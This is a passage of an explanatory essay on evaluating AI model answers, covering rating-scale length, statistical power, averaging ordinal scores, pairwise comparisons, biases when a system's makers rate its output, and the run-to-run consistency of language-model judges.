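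Outside raters also often give the top score. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's 2018 Alexa Prize competition. Each customer rated from one to five how likely they would be to talk to it again. Fives made up 44% of the ratings, and ones and twos about 11% each. An expert who read 50 of the top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a four or less. The expert may have been stricter or judged something other than the customers' enjoyment, but the 50 conversations were evidently not all equally good. Liang and colleagues also cite studies by the Alexa team in which users gave several conversations the same score but had a clear order of preference among them.

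Experts also chose between pairs of conversations that customers had scored. When the scores differed by one point, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation in 45% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the scores differed by four points, they did so in 16% of cases. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in customers' standards, since thousands of people supplied the ratings. A single author who scores both answers should do better, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence that one answer is better.

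A high share of 5s can be accurate if nearly every answer solves the customer's problem. The ratings are then enough to show that the assistant works, but a team that wants to know which of two working versions is better needs a harder criterion or a different method.

### More points on the scale

Adding categories is the obvious remedy for a scale with few of them, and psychologists have studied it for a century, partly because little evidence supports the usual number. According to the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), there is no conclusive evidence that even Likert tested his scale before using it in his doctoral work.

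Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to judge a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone answered the same five questions, on qualities such as promptness and cleanliness, on each of eleven scales in random order. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 options, and on the eleventh, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. Each person also gave an overall rating, and 129 people repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

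| Response options | Correlation with the same people's later scores | Correlation with overall rating | Ease of use, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 83.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.3 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74.1 |

Preston and Colman found only small differences between five and seven options, none of them statistically significant, and the two scales separated the most satisfied third of respondents from the least satisfied equally well. They conclude that scales with seven, nine or ten options are generally preferable and that the popularity of five-point scales is less justified, but their figures give weaker support than this conclusion suggests. People found the five-point scale the easiest, though they felt that longer scales let them express themselves better. However, the correlations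 with the overall rating use the total of five questions, which hides some of the coarseness of each question, so a single five-point score might lose more information.

Finstad (2010), in *Response Interpolation and Scale Sensitivity*, looked for signs that people wanted to answer between the points of a scale. Intel employees tried out workplace software and then answered a ten-item usability questionnaire aloud. Of the 88 people who used five-point items, 11 gave answers such as "3.5" or "between 3 and 4", for a total of 22 such answers. None of the 84 people who used seven-point items did so. Finstad takes this as evidence that five points are not sensitive enough. But the 22 answers were only 2.5% of the 880 given on the five-point scale, and the two groups had tested different software, which may also have contributed to the difference. The study also did not test whether seven-point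 scores were better at separating good software from bad.

Scales with more than seven points seem to add little. In *User Experience Rating Scales with 7, 11, or 101 Points*, Lewis and Erdinç (2017) had 58 students in Turkey rate their experience of software and found no difference between 7-, 11- and 101-point scales in reliability or in agreement with other measures. The earlier research they reviewed recommended anywhere from five to nine options, and in one study five-point items gave better data than items with seven or eleven. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Simms and colleagues, the research behind the Buffalo announcement, that randomly assigned people to questionnaires with two to eleven options. Four or fewer options often reduced precision, and more than six generally brought no improvement.

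The evidence from human raters thus agrees with the model calculation. A team that moves from five points to seven can expect a small gain at most, and none if its raters go on giving nine answers in ten the highest score. Reproducibility may even favour shorter scales, since studies with fewer response options have reproduced better. (Language models may need a different scale length from people.)

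### Studies with too few answers

Hardly any study rates 610 answers per version. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons between a new model and the best older one, all using human ratings on Likert-type scales, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item.

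Card and colleagues simulated such studies to find out what differences they could detect. They first used several large collections of ratings to estimate how much texts differ in quality and how much raters differ in generosity and in which system they prefer. They then generated artificial ratings with a known difference between two systems and counted how often a statistical test detected it. With three raters, 100 items and the amount of variation typical of most of their data, a study had too little power unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale required ten or more ratings of each of the 100 items. A study in which two authors rate answers to 50 questions has fewer raters and fewer items than the three-rater design that had too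 little power.

A study with low power also exaggerates the differences it finds. In the crowded model, with 50 answers per version, the averages have to be about 0.105 points apart to be statistically significant. The true gap is 0.043, so a team that gets a significant result would report more than twice the real difference in scores.

Having few raters is also a problem because common statistical tests count every score as separate evidence. If one author likes B's friendlier tone, that preference affects all 50 of the author's scores for B, and the test treats it as 50 independent signs of quality. Steen and Markert simulated ratings of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three raters judged every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, although the intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

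A *mixed-effects model* reduces such false alarms by estimating how much raters and documents vary and allowing for it, but it has low statistical power when there are few raters. If the only raters are two authors, no analysis can establish much about what other people would prefer, however many answers the authors score.

Rating more answers usually helps more than rating the same ones again. Steen and Markert found that, for comparing systems, a fixed number of judgements gives more statistical power if each rater judges separate documents. The two authors could each rate the answers to a separate set of 50 questions, for a total of 100, but they would lose the double ratings that show how closely they agree.

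### What an average assumes

All the calculations so far compare averages, which treat the steps between scores as equal. Suppose one version gets a 5 for half of its answers and a 2 for the other half, while the other version gets a 3 for every answer. The first version has the higher average, 3.5 compared with 3.0.

Now suppose that the raters see a 2 as nearly useless and a 3 as nearly good, so that the five scores are worth 1, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The first version's average falls to 3.25, halfway between 5 and 1.5, and the second version's rises to 4.0, which reverses their order even though the ratings haven't changed.

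Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to average ordinal scores. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, notes that most psychology students learn the psychologist S. S. Stevens's four levels of measurement, which include ordinal and interval. *Ordinal* numbers give only an order, as places in a race do, while *interval* numbers also have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. On a strict reading, nobody should average ordinal scores. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into how people use computers, takes this view and endorses Liddell and Kruschke's argument that even averaging several ordinal items does not produce an interval measure.

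Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that average scores can mislead even if the steps between scores are equal. For example, a rater might feel quality as a number between 0 and 5 and round any fraction up to the next whole score. All of one version's answers have a quality of 4.0 and get a 4. Half of the other version's answers have a quality of 4.1 and get a 5, and half have a quality of 3.1 and get a 4. The second version is worse on average, at 3.6 against 4.0, but its average score is higher, at 4.5 against 4.0. They prove that such a reversal is possible only when the true difference is less than one point. Most improvements to AI systems are probably smaller than that.

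They raise two further objections that apply to averages on any scale. The first is that an average can hide rare but serious failures. An assistant that insults one customer in 500 might lose only 0.008 points, yet its owner might withdraw it at once. The second is that a rater who uses the whole range from 1 to 5 influences the average far more than one who uses only 4 and 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that combining people's scores is sound only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same values. Translators can come close to such agreement with examples of correct and incorrect translations, but there is no single best story or piece of advice.

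In a test of the theory, 90 crowd workers each read five stories by people and five by each of four sizes of the language model GPT-3. Earlier research suggested five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one (three comparisons), people should beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model should tie. Five-point ratings produced two of these results. The alternative was to ask each worker, after reading, for the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than another, and this produced all five.

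The experiment is less damaging to ratings than the count of misses suggests. The average scores put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a lack of data because they calculate that their tests had almost perfect power at the differences observed. With that much power, those differences would have been significant, so a lack of data could still explain the result. In the third miss, workers rated the largest model's stories 0.39 points above the human ones. A tie was expected because people in other research could not tell the two apart, but a reader can prefer one story to another without knowing which of them a person wrote.

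Researchers who accept the objection to averages can use *ordinal regression*, which relies only on the order of the scores. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, explain one form of it, the ordered probit model. Raters perceive quality on a continuous scale, and four thresholds divide that scale into five scores. The probability that an answer gets the score k is

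P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − m) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − m)

Here m is the version's average quality, τₖ is the threshold between scores k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The analysis estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so the steps can differ in width. It also estimates the distance between the two versions' curves. The model calculation above has the same structure, but its thresholds are fixed in advance.

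Howcroft and Rieser repeated the simulations by Card and colleagues with both kinds of analysis. Ordinal regression had more power in every setting, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the standard method with 100. This advantage may not hold generally, because they generated the artificial ratings from an ordered probit model, which favours the analysis that makes the same assumptions. They also simulated only real differences, so the comparison doesn't show how often either method would find a difference where none exists.

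The advantage of an ordinal analysis was greatest when ratings varied a lot and the differences were small. It nearly disappears in the simple model above with five evenly filled grades. There, comparing averages takes about 195 answers per version, the same as an ordinal analysis, even though the grades cover unequal ranges of quality. When the scores are almost all 4s and 5s, both methods need about 610 answers, because no analysis can recover distinctions that the raters did not record.

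To check whether the spacing matters, compare the two versions' shares of answers at 5, at 4 or above, at 3 or above, and at 2 or above. If one version has the larger share at every level, its average is higher whatever the scores are worth, provided that a higher score is worth more. In the reversed example, one version had more answers at 4 or above and the other had more at 3 or above, so the spacing decided which had the higher average. The running example has only 4s and 5s, so B has the higher average under any spacing, although its lead may still be luck.

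The best defence of averages for comparing two versions is that they are easy to understand and give a sense of how large the difference is. Readers can also tell whether averages are safe to use if they can see how many answers got each score. Wolfert and colleagues cite research in which treating ratings as continuous caused problems mainly on scales with fewer than five options. Howcroft and Rieser themselves allow for simpler methods where the differences are large.

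### Choosing the better answer

In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The rater can prefer one answer even if both would get a 5 on a five-point scale.

In the model calculation, if raters always recognised the better answer, B would win 58% of the comparisons. The team would then need about 275 pairs for 80% power, compared with 610 answers per version on the crowded scale. If the quality of the two answers to a question correlates at 0.5, the team would need about 140 questions with pairs and 475 with ratings. Real raters make mistakes, particularly when two answers are nearly equal, so these figures show the most that pairs could save.

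In their gesture study, Wolfert and colleagues compared five-point ratings with side-by-side choices. The 100 participants watched short videos of an animated figure that gestured while it spoke, with movements generated by three models of different quality. Each participant rated some videos from 1 to 5 for how human-like they were and chose between videos shown side by side, with the option of calling them equal.

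| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, average of 12 people | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, single person | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average time per page | 31 seconds | 25 seconds |

Pairwise comparisons were significantly more reliable and slightly faster. Some of the time saved may be because participants could play two videos at once only in the pairwise version. Agreement between individuals was low with either method. Both methods showed a larger gap between the models known to differ a lot than between those known to differ a little, so the extra reliability did not change the conclusions.

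Which method works better depends on how the quality varies. Steen and Markert had people both rank and rate summaries of the same article. For coherence, on which the summaries differed a good deal, alpha was 0.43 for rankings and 0.22 for ratings. For repetition, it was 0.18 for rankings and 0.27 for ratings. Most summaries had no repetition and received the top score of 7. The ranking task did not allow ties, so raters had to invent an order among equally good summaries. In the running example, if many of A's and B's answers are equally helpful, forced choices between them will be arbitrary, so raters would need a "no difference" option.

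This also shows that scores can crowd at the top for two reasons. Sometimes raters can see differences among the 5s that the scale can't record, as the Alexa team found, and comparing answers in pairs then recovers information. In the case of repetition, there were few such differences to recover.

*Best-worst scaling* extends pairwise comparison to several answers at once by having the rater pick the best and the worst from a small set. With four answers, those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs. An answer's score can be the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. Wolfert and colleagues cite a study of first impressions of faces in which best-worst scaling gave more consistent results than ratings when repeated. With only two versions, it is the same as pairwise comparison.

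The main drawback of choosing between two answers is that it gives no absolute level of quality. Wolfert and colleagues point out that a large win for one method over another may mean only that one is poor and the other very poor. If B beats A on 40 of 50 questions, the team still doesn't know whether B solves customers' problems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that the organisers of an annual machine-translation competition relied on rankings until 2016, when trials of ratings from 0 to 100 put the systems in much the same order. The organisers adopted the ratings the following year, partly because these also gave an absolute measure of quality.

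A count of wins also ignores how large each win is. Suppose A's answers all deserve a 4, while B's deserve a 5 on 30 questions and a 1 on the other 20. B wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average rating is 3.4, and most teams would rather keep A.

Comparing each of n versions with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is one for two versions, six for four and 45 for ten. With 50 questions, ten versions would need 2,250 comparisons but only 500 ratings. Statistical models can estimate the order of the versions from a sample of the pairs, but this requires further assumptions about how people choose.

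## What goes wrong when the makers of a system rate its answers?

Rating more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects all of a rater's scores. The makers of a system can bias its ratings in at least five ways. They may know which answers came from their system, hope for a particular result, fill gaps in an answer from their own knowledge, write the criteria after seeing the answers, or choose questions that suit the system. Clinical researchers deal with the first by *blinding* the people who assess patients, which means hiding which treatment each patient received. The equivalent for AI answers is to hide which system wrote each one, which removes some of these biases but not others.

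### Knowing the source and hoping for a result

Suppose B's answer leaves out one of four steps. An author who sees that B wrote it may reason that most customers would work out the missing step, and give it a 4. The same author might have given A a 3 for the same omission. Either score is a defensible rating of agreement with "The answer solves the customer's problem", so the author may never notice the double standard.

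Hiding the labels removes this bias if the raters can't tell the versions apart, which is hard to achieve when they also wrote B's instructions. For example, if they instructed B to end every answer with an offer of more help, they can recognize its answers by the last line.

The authors may score all 100 answers generously even when the labels are hidden, because both versions belong to their team and they may want their paper to show that the assistant works. Hiding the labels protects the comparison between A and B, since the generosity applies to both, but it doesn't protect the claim that the assistant averages 4.9 out of 5. The same hope can also influence decisions made after the scoring, when the authors know which version is which, such as whether to drop a question as unfair or which criterion to report first.

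### Evidence from clinical trials

A brief search found no study in which an AI system's makers and outside raters scored the same answers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that studies evaluating models often leave out details about their raters, so such a comparison would be hard to assemble from published papers. The closest measurements come from other fields.

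*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) collected trials in which two sets of assessors scored the same outcome on the same scale, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. The main analysis covered 16 trials with 2,854 patients and conditions from facial wrinkles to Parkinson's disease. According to the blinded assessors, the experimental treatments beat the alternatives by 0.34 standard deviations on average. The unblinded assessors' estimate was 0.23 standard deviations higher, an exaggeration of 68%. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from 14% to 230%, so it is fairly clear that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit, but uncertain by how much.

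The bias varied widely between trials. Unblinded assessors gave the more favourable estimate in ten of the 16, and in a few trials they were slightly harsher on the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that conscientious assessors may overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. The largest gap came from a trial of a wrinkle filler, in which the treating investigators examined patients in person and three blinded investigators scored photographs. The filler's advantage was 1.57 standard deviations in the treating investigators' ratings and 0.47 in the blinded investigators' ratings. Other research had reported an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for that wrinkle scale, so good agreement between raters does not rule out this kind of bias. If both authors in the running example want B to win, their shared preference may make them agree more.

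Some of the 0.23 gap may have causes other than assessors knowing the treatment. For instance, a photograph can hide what a direct examination reveals. The gap was only 0.09, with a confidence interval including zero, in the six trials where both sets of assessors used the same type of procedure, and 0.30 in the other ten. These subgroups are too small to be conclusive, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues concluded that such differences in design did not seem to explain the result.

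The analysis most relevant to author rating tested whether the bias was larger in trials where the unblinded assessors were more involved. Two investigators scored involvement in each trial as a rough sign of how much the assessors wanted the treatment to succeed. The bias was not significantly larger where involvement was high, but with 16 trials the analysis could have detected only a strong relationship. Hróbjartsson and colleagues still expect the bias to be well above average where assessors clearly favour one side, which seems reasonable, but their data don't demonstrate it.

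The bias probably depends on how much judgement an outcome requires. The gap was 0.29 in the 13 trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 in the three with moderately subjective ones, although this difference could be due to chance. A later review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found that blinding assessors made almost no difference on average when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also concludes that trials without blinded assessors may overstate benefits, though it rates the evidence from comparing different trials as low in certainty. For AI answers, this suggests that authors have little room for bias when they check whether a menu exists and much more when they judge whether an answer is helpful.

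A bias of 0.23 standard deviations would matter if it affected ratings of AI answers, though nobody has shown that it does. In the running example, nine scores in ten are 5s and the rest are 4s, so the standard deviation is 0.3 points. The bias would be about 0.07 points, nearly as large as B's lead of 0.08.

If the makers' ratings are biased, a larger study is more likely to find a false difference. Suppose that versions A and B are equally good, but the makers' ratings favour B by 0.23 standard deviations. With 50 answers per version, a standard test would find B significantly better about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the ratings were unbiased. With 300 answers per version, the figure would rise to about 80%.

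*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove such a bias once it has entered the data. Authors who have scored the answers with the labels showing can hide them and score again, but they may remember which version wrote which answer. Blinding is already routine in some fields. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* looked at 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, although five did not explain how.

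### Outside raters who want to please the maker

People who did not help build a system can also favour it because of who is asking. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. Some were students at an elite science institute, and the others drove auto rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis. The interviewer played a short music video on each of two phones, said that one phone used her new video player, and asked which looked better.

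In the first experiment, the phones and the videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. In the second experiment, one video had a visibly poorer picture. When the interviewer claimed neither phone as hers, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the poor video. When a foreign interviewer working through a translator presented that video as her own, 27 of 50 preferred it. Among students, the number rose from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

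The interviewer called her player "new", so some participants may have favoured it for its novelty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the drivers heard the same description from a local interviewer and only 18 of 50 preferred the poor video. Some participants may also have praised the player only to be polite, but scores inflated by politeness raise an average as much as sincere ones do.

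The study shows a risk in asking other people to rate a team's work, but not how makers rate their own, since all the participants were outsiders. If the team asks a colleague from another department to score the answers and mentions that B is the new version, the colleague knows which result the team would welcome. The effect may be weaker between people of similar standing. With identical videos, drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's phone by 35 to 7, while students favoured the local interviewer's by 24 to 14, a margin that could be due to chance. Hiding the source of the answers removes this bias too, as long as the person handing them over doesn't hint at the source.

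### Biases that remain when the source is hidden

When makers rate their own system's answers, they can fill in missing details from memory. Suppose an answer tells the customer to "reset the key in settings", and the software has three settings pages. The makers know which page to open, so they read the answer as complete, but the customer doesn't know and gives up. Hiding which version wrote each answer can't prevent this, because the makers still know the software. Filling gaps can also distort the comparison between versions. If version B's new instructions ask for shorter answers, B will leave out more steps, the makers will supply more of them from memory, and B's ratings will be too high relative to the other version's.

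This argument rests on how people read. No measurement comparable to the trials above supports it, but related research in psychology makes it plausible. Elangovan and colleagues describe evidence that people are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to process, and that repetition and familiarity make processing easier. Outside raters can also mistake smooth writing for accuracy. But a system's maker has probably read hundreds of its answers and knows the product's vocabulary, so may be especially likely to accept a wrong answer in the usual wording.

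Writing the criteria after reading the answers can bias the result. The two authors read the answers, notice that B is friendlier, and add a criterion for tone. They then hide the labels and score tone fairly, and B wins. The scores may be accurate, but the authors added the criterion because they had seen that B would do well on it. If they had noticed that A gave more precise error codes, they might have added a criterion for precision instead.

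Medicine offers some indirect evidence. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 300 schizophrenia trials, which were more likely to report positive results when they used unpublished, unvalidated scales. It also cites changing scales during a trial as a possible reason so many results favoured new arthritis drugs. These are associations, and researchers who don't use an established scale may also be less careful in other ways.

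Reading answers before writing criteria is often the only way to discover failures that nobody foresaw. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, for example, refined their coding categories through trial rounds and discussion. The bias arises when authors score the same answers they used to develop the criteria.

The makers' choice of questions can bias the comparison. Suppose B is 0.5 points better than A on installation questions and 0.2 points worse on everything else. The team collected many of its 50 questions while repairing the assistant's installation advice, so 60% are about installation, compared with 20% of real customers' questions. B then scores 0.22 points higher than A in the study but would score 0.06 points lower on customers' questions, even if every score is accurate and every label is hidden.

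Teams without users find this especially hard to avoid, because they have no record of what people ask. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 researchers and engineers who work on text-generating systems and a survey of another 61. Of those surveyed, 26% had no plans to put their system into use, and one interviewee said they usually try not to think about users.

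Outside raters would correct the gap-filling, but they would inherit the team's criteria and questions.

| Source of bias | Effect of hiding which system wrote the answer | Effect of using outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which answers are one's own | Removes it, unless the style gives the source away | Reduces it, if nobody tells them whose system it is |
| Hoping for a result | Removes favouritism between versions, but not general generosity | Reduces it, unless they want to please the makers |
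| Filling gaps from one's own knowledge | None | Removes it, if they don't know the product |
| Writing the criteria after seeing the answers | None | None, if they use the same criteria |
| Choosing the questions | None | None, if they rate the same answers |

### What only users can report

With care, authors can judge well whether an answer is correct, but they can't report whether a customer understood it, trusted it or managed to follow it. An author's score for clarity is a prediction of how someone else will read the text, though studies often treat it as a measurement. Some of the health studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues had clinicians score how comprehensible answers would be to patients, and only nine of the 71 used panels that combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

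Experts and users can rate the same conversations differently. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people talked with AI coaching agents and rated each conversation on 19 questions. Three experts read the same 155 transcripts and answered the same questions on the same scale. Agreement between the experts' average and the users' ratings was low to moderate. It was by far the lowest on questions about motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach helps people find their own reasons to change. This is understandable, because users know whether a conversation motivated them, while experts have to infer it from the transcript.

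These experts were not rating their own system, so blinding would not have removed the gap. The gap also doesn't mean that the experts were wrong. When raters judge whether the agent understood the user, for example, the user's experience is part of what the question measures, but the expert may be the better judge of whether the coaching advice was sound.

Some researchers ask raters to imagine themselves as users. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) told raters to suppose that they had sent the prompt themselves, and to score from 1 to 5 how happy they would be with each response. This may direct raters' attention to usefulness. But those raters hadn't made the systems they rated, so we can't tell from their scores whether the instructions would correct a maker's bias. A maker who imagines being a customer still knows, for instance, where the settings page is, and may not notice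 when an answer fails to explain how to find it.

Even users' ratings don't show whether users can act on an answer. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. They also note that appearance strongly influences first impressions but matters much less after longer use, so a rating given right after reading probably overstates the value of polish. To learn whether customers can follow B's answers, the team has to observe what customers do next, for example whether they complete the repair or contact support again.

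In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 89% of respondents considered measures based on how people use a live system to be reliable, but only 30% evaluated their systems with live users (12% of academics and 46% of other respondents). A university group without a live product may have no users to observe, which is one reason its members rate the answers themselves.

### The case for author rating

The best argument for author rating is expertise, since the makers of a specialised product may be the only experts on it. The two authors know that the menu in B's answer doesn't exist. An outside rater would have to install the software to find out, and might instead reward the answer's confident tone. An interviewee in the study by Zhou and colleagues said that people are often impressed by machine-written text that a researcher would recognise as safe and generic. In the survey, 87% believed that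 experts often or always contribute something that ordinary crowdsourcing can't.

Crowd workers, the usual alternative, have well-known weaknesses. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), three or more workers chose the better of two chatbot responses, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.1 and 0.5. In a chatbot competition described in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024), the organisers planted a deliberately poor model among the entries and kept only the workers whose ratings separated it from the others.

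Both cases are less damaging to crowd work than they look. The 2020 study could still rank systems with statistical significance despite the low kappas, for the reasons given earlier about averages, and the organisers could use the planted model as a practical way to exclude careless workers. But such a screen can't make up for missing expertise. A worker who easily spots a nonsensical chatbot may still miss a plausible answer that sends customers to the wrong page.

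Insiders are also cheaper and faster than outside experts, who would need an introduction to the product. But at three minutes per answer, each author still needs five hours to score 100 answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who did part of their own coding, put the cost of coding 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers at about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task. Their work was more demanding than five-point rating, but it shows that careful expert judgement is expensive even inside a research group. Half of the people surveyed by Zhou and colleagues listed expert annotators among the three resources that most limited their evaluations.

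Speed matters most in early development, when a team may change the assistant's instructions several times a day. If B starts to ignore half of every question, the team can see this at once by reading twenty answers after each change, and no outside panel could work that fast. Of those surveyed, 77% often or always read their system's output themselves, though only 38% of this group usually followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading many samples and picking whichever version seemed better overall.

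Informal rating does little harm in debugging. Developers are looking for faults, so they have a reason to be strict, and they can reverse a bad decision the next day. It does more harm when they publish the same impressions as scores in a paper, because they then have a reason to be lenient and readers can't see how they chose the examples.

Privacy is another reason to keep ratings inside the team. Customers' questions may contain names, account numbers or business details, and the team may have no right to send them to a crowdsourcing platform. Removing those details takes time and can remove context that a rater needs. But this problem mainly concerns raters from outside the company. A colleague who did not help build the assistant may be allowed to read the questions and would still count as an outside rater.

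In the survey, 71% of practitioners considered manual inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 56% for crowdsourcing. These are opinions from a small sample recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and people who inspect their own systems have a reason to think they do it well. Zhou and colleagues also warn that experts may represent users even less well than other raters do, and may bring shared biases to the evaluation.

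Readers can check some claims based on authors' own ratings. If the authors report that B sent customers to a missing menu in 3 of 50 answers, and they print those answers, anyone with the software can confirm it. The finding is also more believable because it runs against the authors' interest. A report that they found no serious errors is weaker evidence, since they could miss errors by mentally filling gaps in the answers or by hoping the system does well.

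A comparison with the labels hidden can also support the team's own choice between A and B, if the difference is large, the team fixed the criteria beforehand and the questions resemble those that customers ask. It is weaker evidence of the absolute level of quality, because a generous team raises both averages. To claim that customers understand or trust the answers, the team would need to ask customers.

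## Does a language model give the same answer the same score twice?

An LLM judge can rate the team's 100 answers in minutes, so it can easily rate them again. Because of how a language model produces a score, the two sets of scores often differ even though the answers and instructions are the same.

### From the prompt to the digit

The judge receives a prompt with the question, the answer, the criterion and the scale. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) includes the prompts used to rate summaries of news articles. One asks for a coherence score from 1 to 5 and defines coherence as how well the summary is structured. It tells the judge to read the article, check that the summary presents the key points clearly, and give a score. It ends with "Coherence:", after which the model should write only a number. Other prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving the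 score.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. When the next token is the score, nearly all the probability should fall on the digits from 1 to 5. The software then either takes the most probable digit or uses sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

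Suppose the judge reads both versions' answers to question 12 and arrives at these probabilities:

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| B's answer | 5% | 45% | 50% |

If the software always takes the most probable digit, both answers get a 5 every time. If it samples, B's answer gets a 5 in half the runs and usually a 4 in the others. Two runs would give B's answer different scores 54.5% of the time.

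A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%, which favours the most likely digit. At 0, it always takes the most likely digit. Lowering the temperature helps little when two digits are almost equally likely. B's answer would still get a 4 about 45% of the time at 0.5, and about 26% of the time at 0.1.

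Sampling also makes averages less certain. At a temperature of 1, the scores for B's answer have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If every answer varied this much, the average of 50 answers would typically move by about 0.08 points from run to run, as much as B's lead in the authors' ratings. Averaging five runs would reduce this to about 0.04 points.

### Using all the probabilities

The most probable digit is the same for both answers, but the judge's probabilities clearly favour A's. A *probability-weighted score* keeps that information by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results:

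score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

A's answer gets 4.80 and B's gets 4.45, so they no longer tie. The scores are also the same in every run, as long as the model calculates the same probabilities.

This average comes from G-Eval, an evaluation method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, G-Eval drew 20 scores from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 and weighted them by their probabilities. For B's answer, an average of 20 draws would typically be within about 0.13 points of 4.45. Reading the probabilities directly takes only one run, but the model's provider has to reveal them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that most of the providers did not reveal them. Without the probabilities, a team can only estimate the average from repeated runs.

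When a judge reasons before scoring, its score probabilities from one run can be a poor guide to how the score varies between runs. It may write that an answer leaves out a step and then be almost certain to give a 4, but in another run it may overlook the missing step and be almost certain to give a 5. Averaging several complete runs is safer.

### How much scores change between runs

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. Each judge scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the steadiest judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most frequent score for that answer. The figure was 40% to 50% for the least steady, which included Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge.

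Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.6, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each judge's scores were across runs.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary fit the article? (yes or no) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Which conversation is better? (ties allowed) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

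On the second task, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

The same judges also rated the summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were very inconsistent on fluency. Crowded scores can pull alpha towards 0, so they may be part of the reason, but only if the judges' scores were more crowded on fluency. Human raters gave about as many fives for factual consistency as for fluency.

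Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had earlier measured repeat consistency with *McDonald's omega* (ω). Omega treats each run as a noisy measurement of one underlying judgement. If the errors in different runs are independent, the formula is

ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances]

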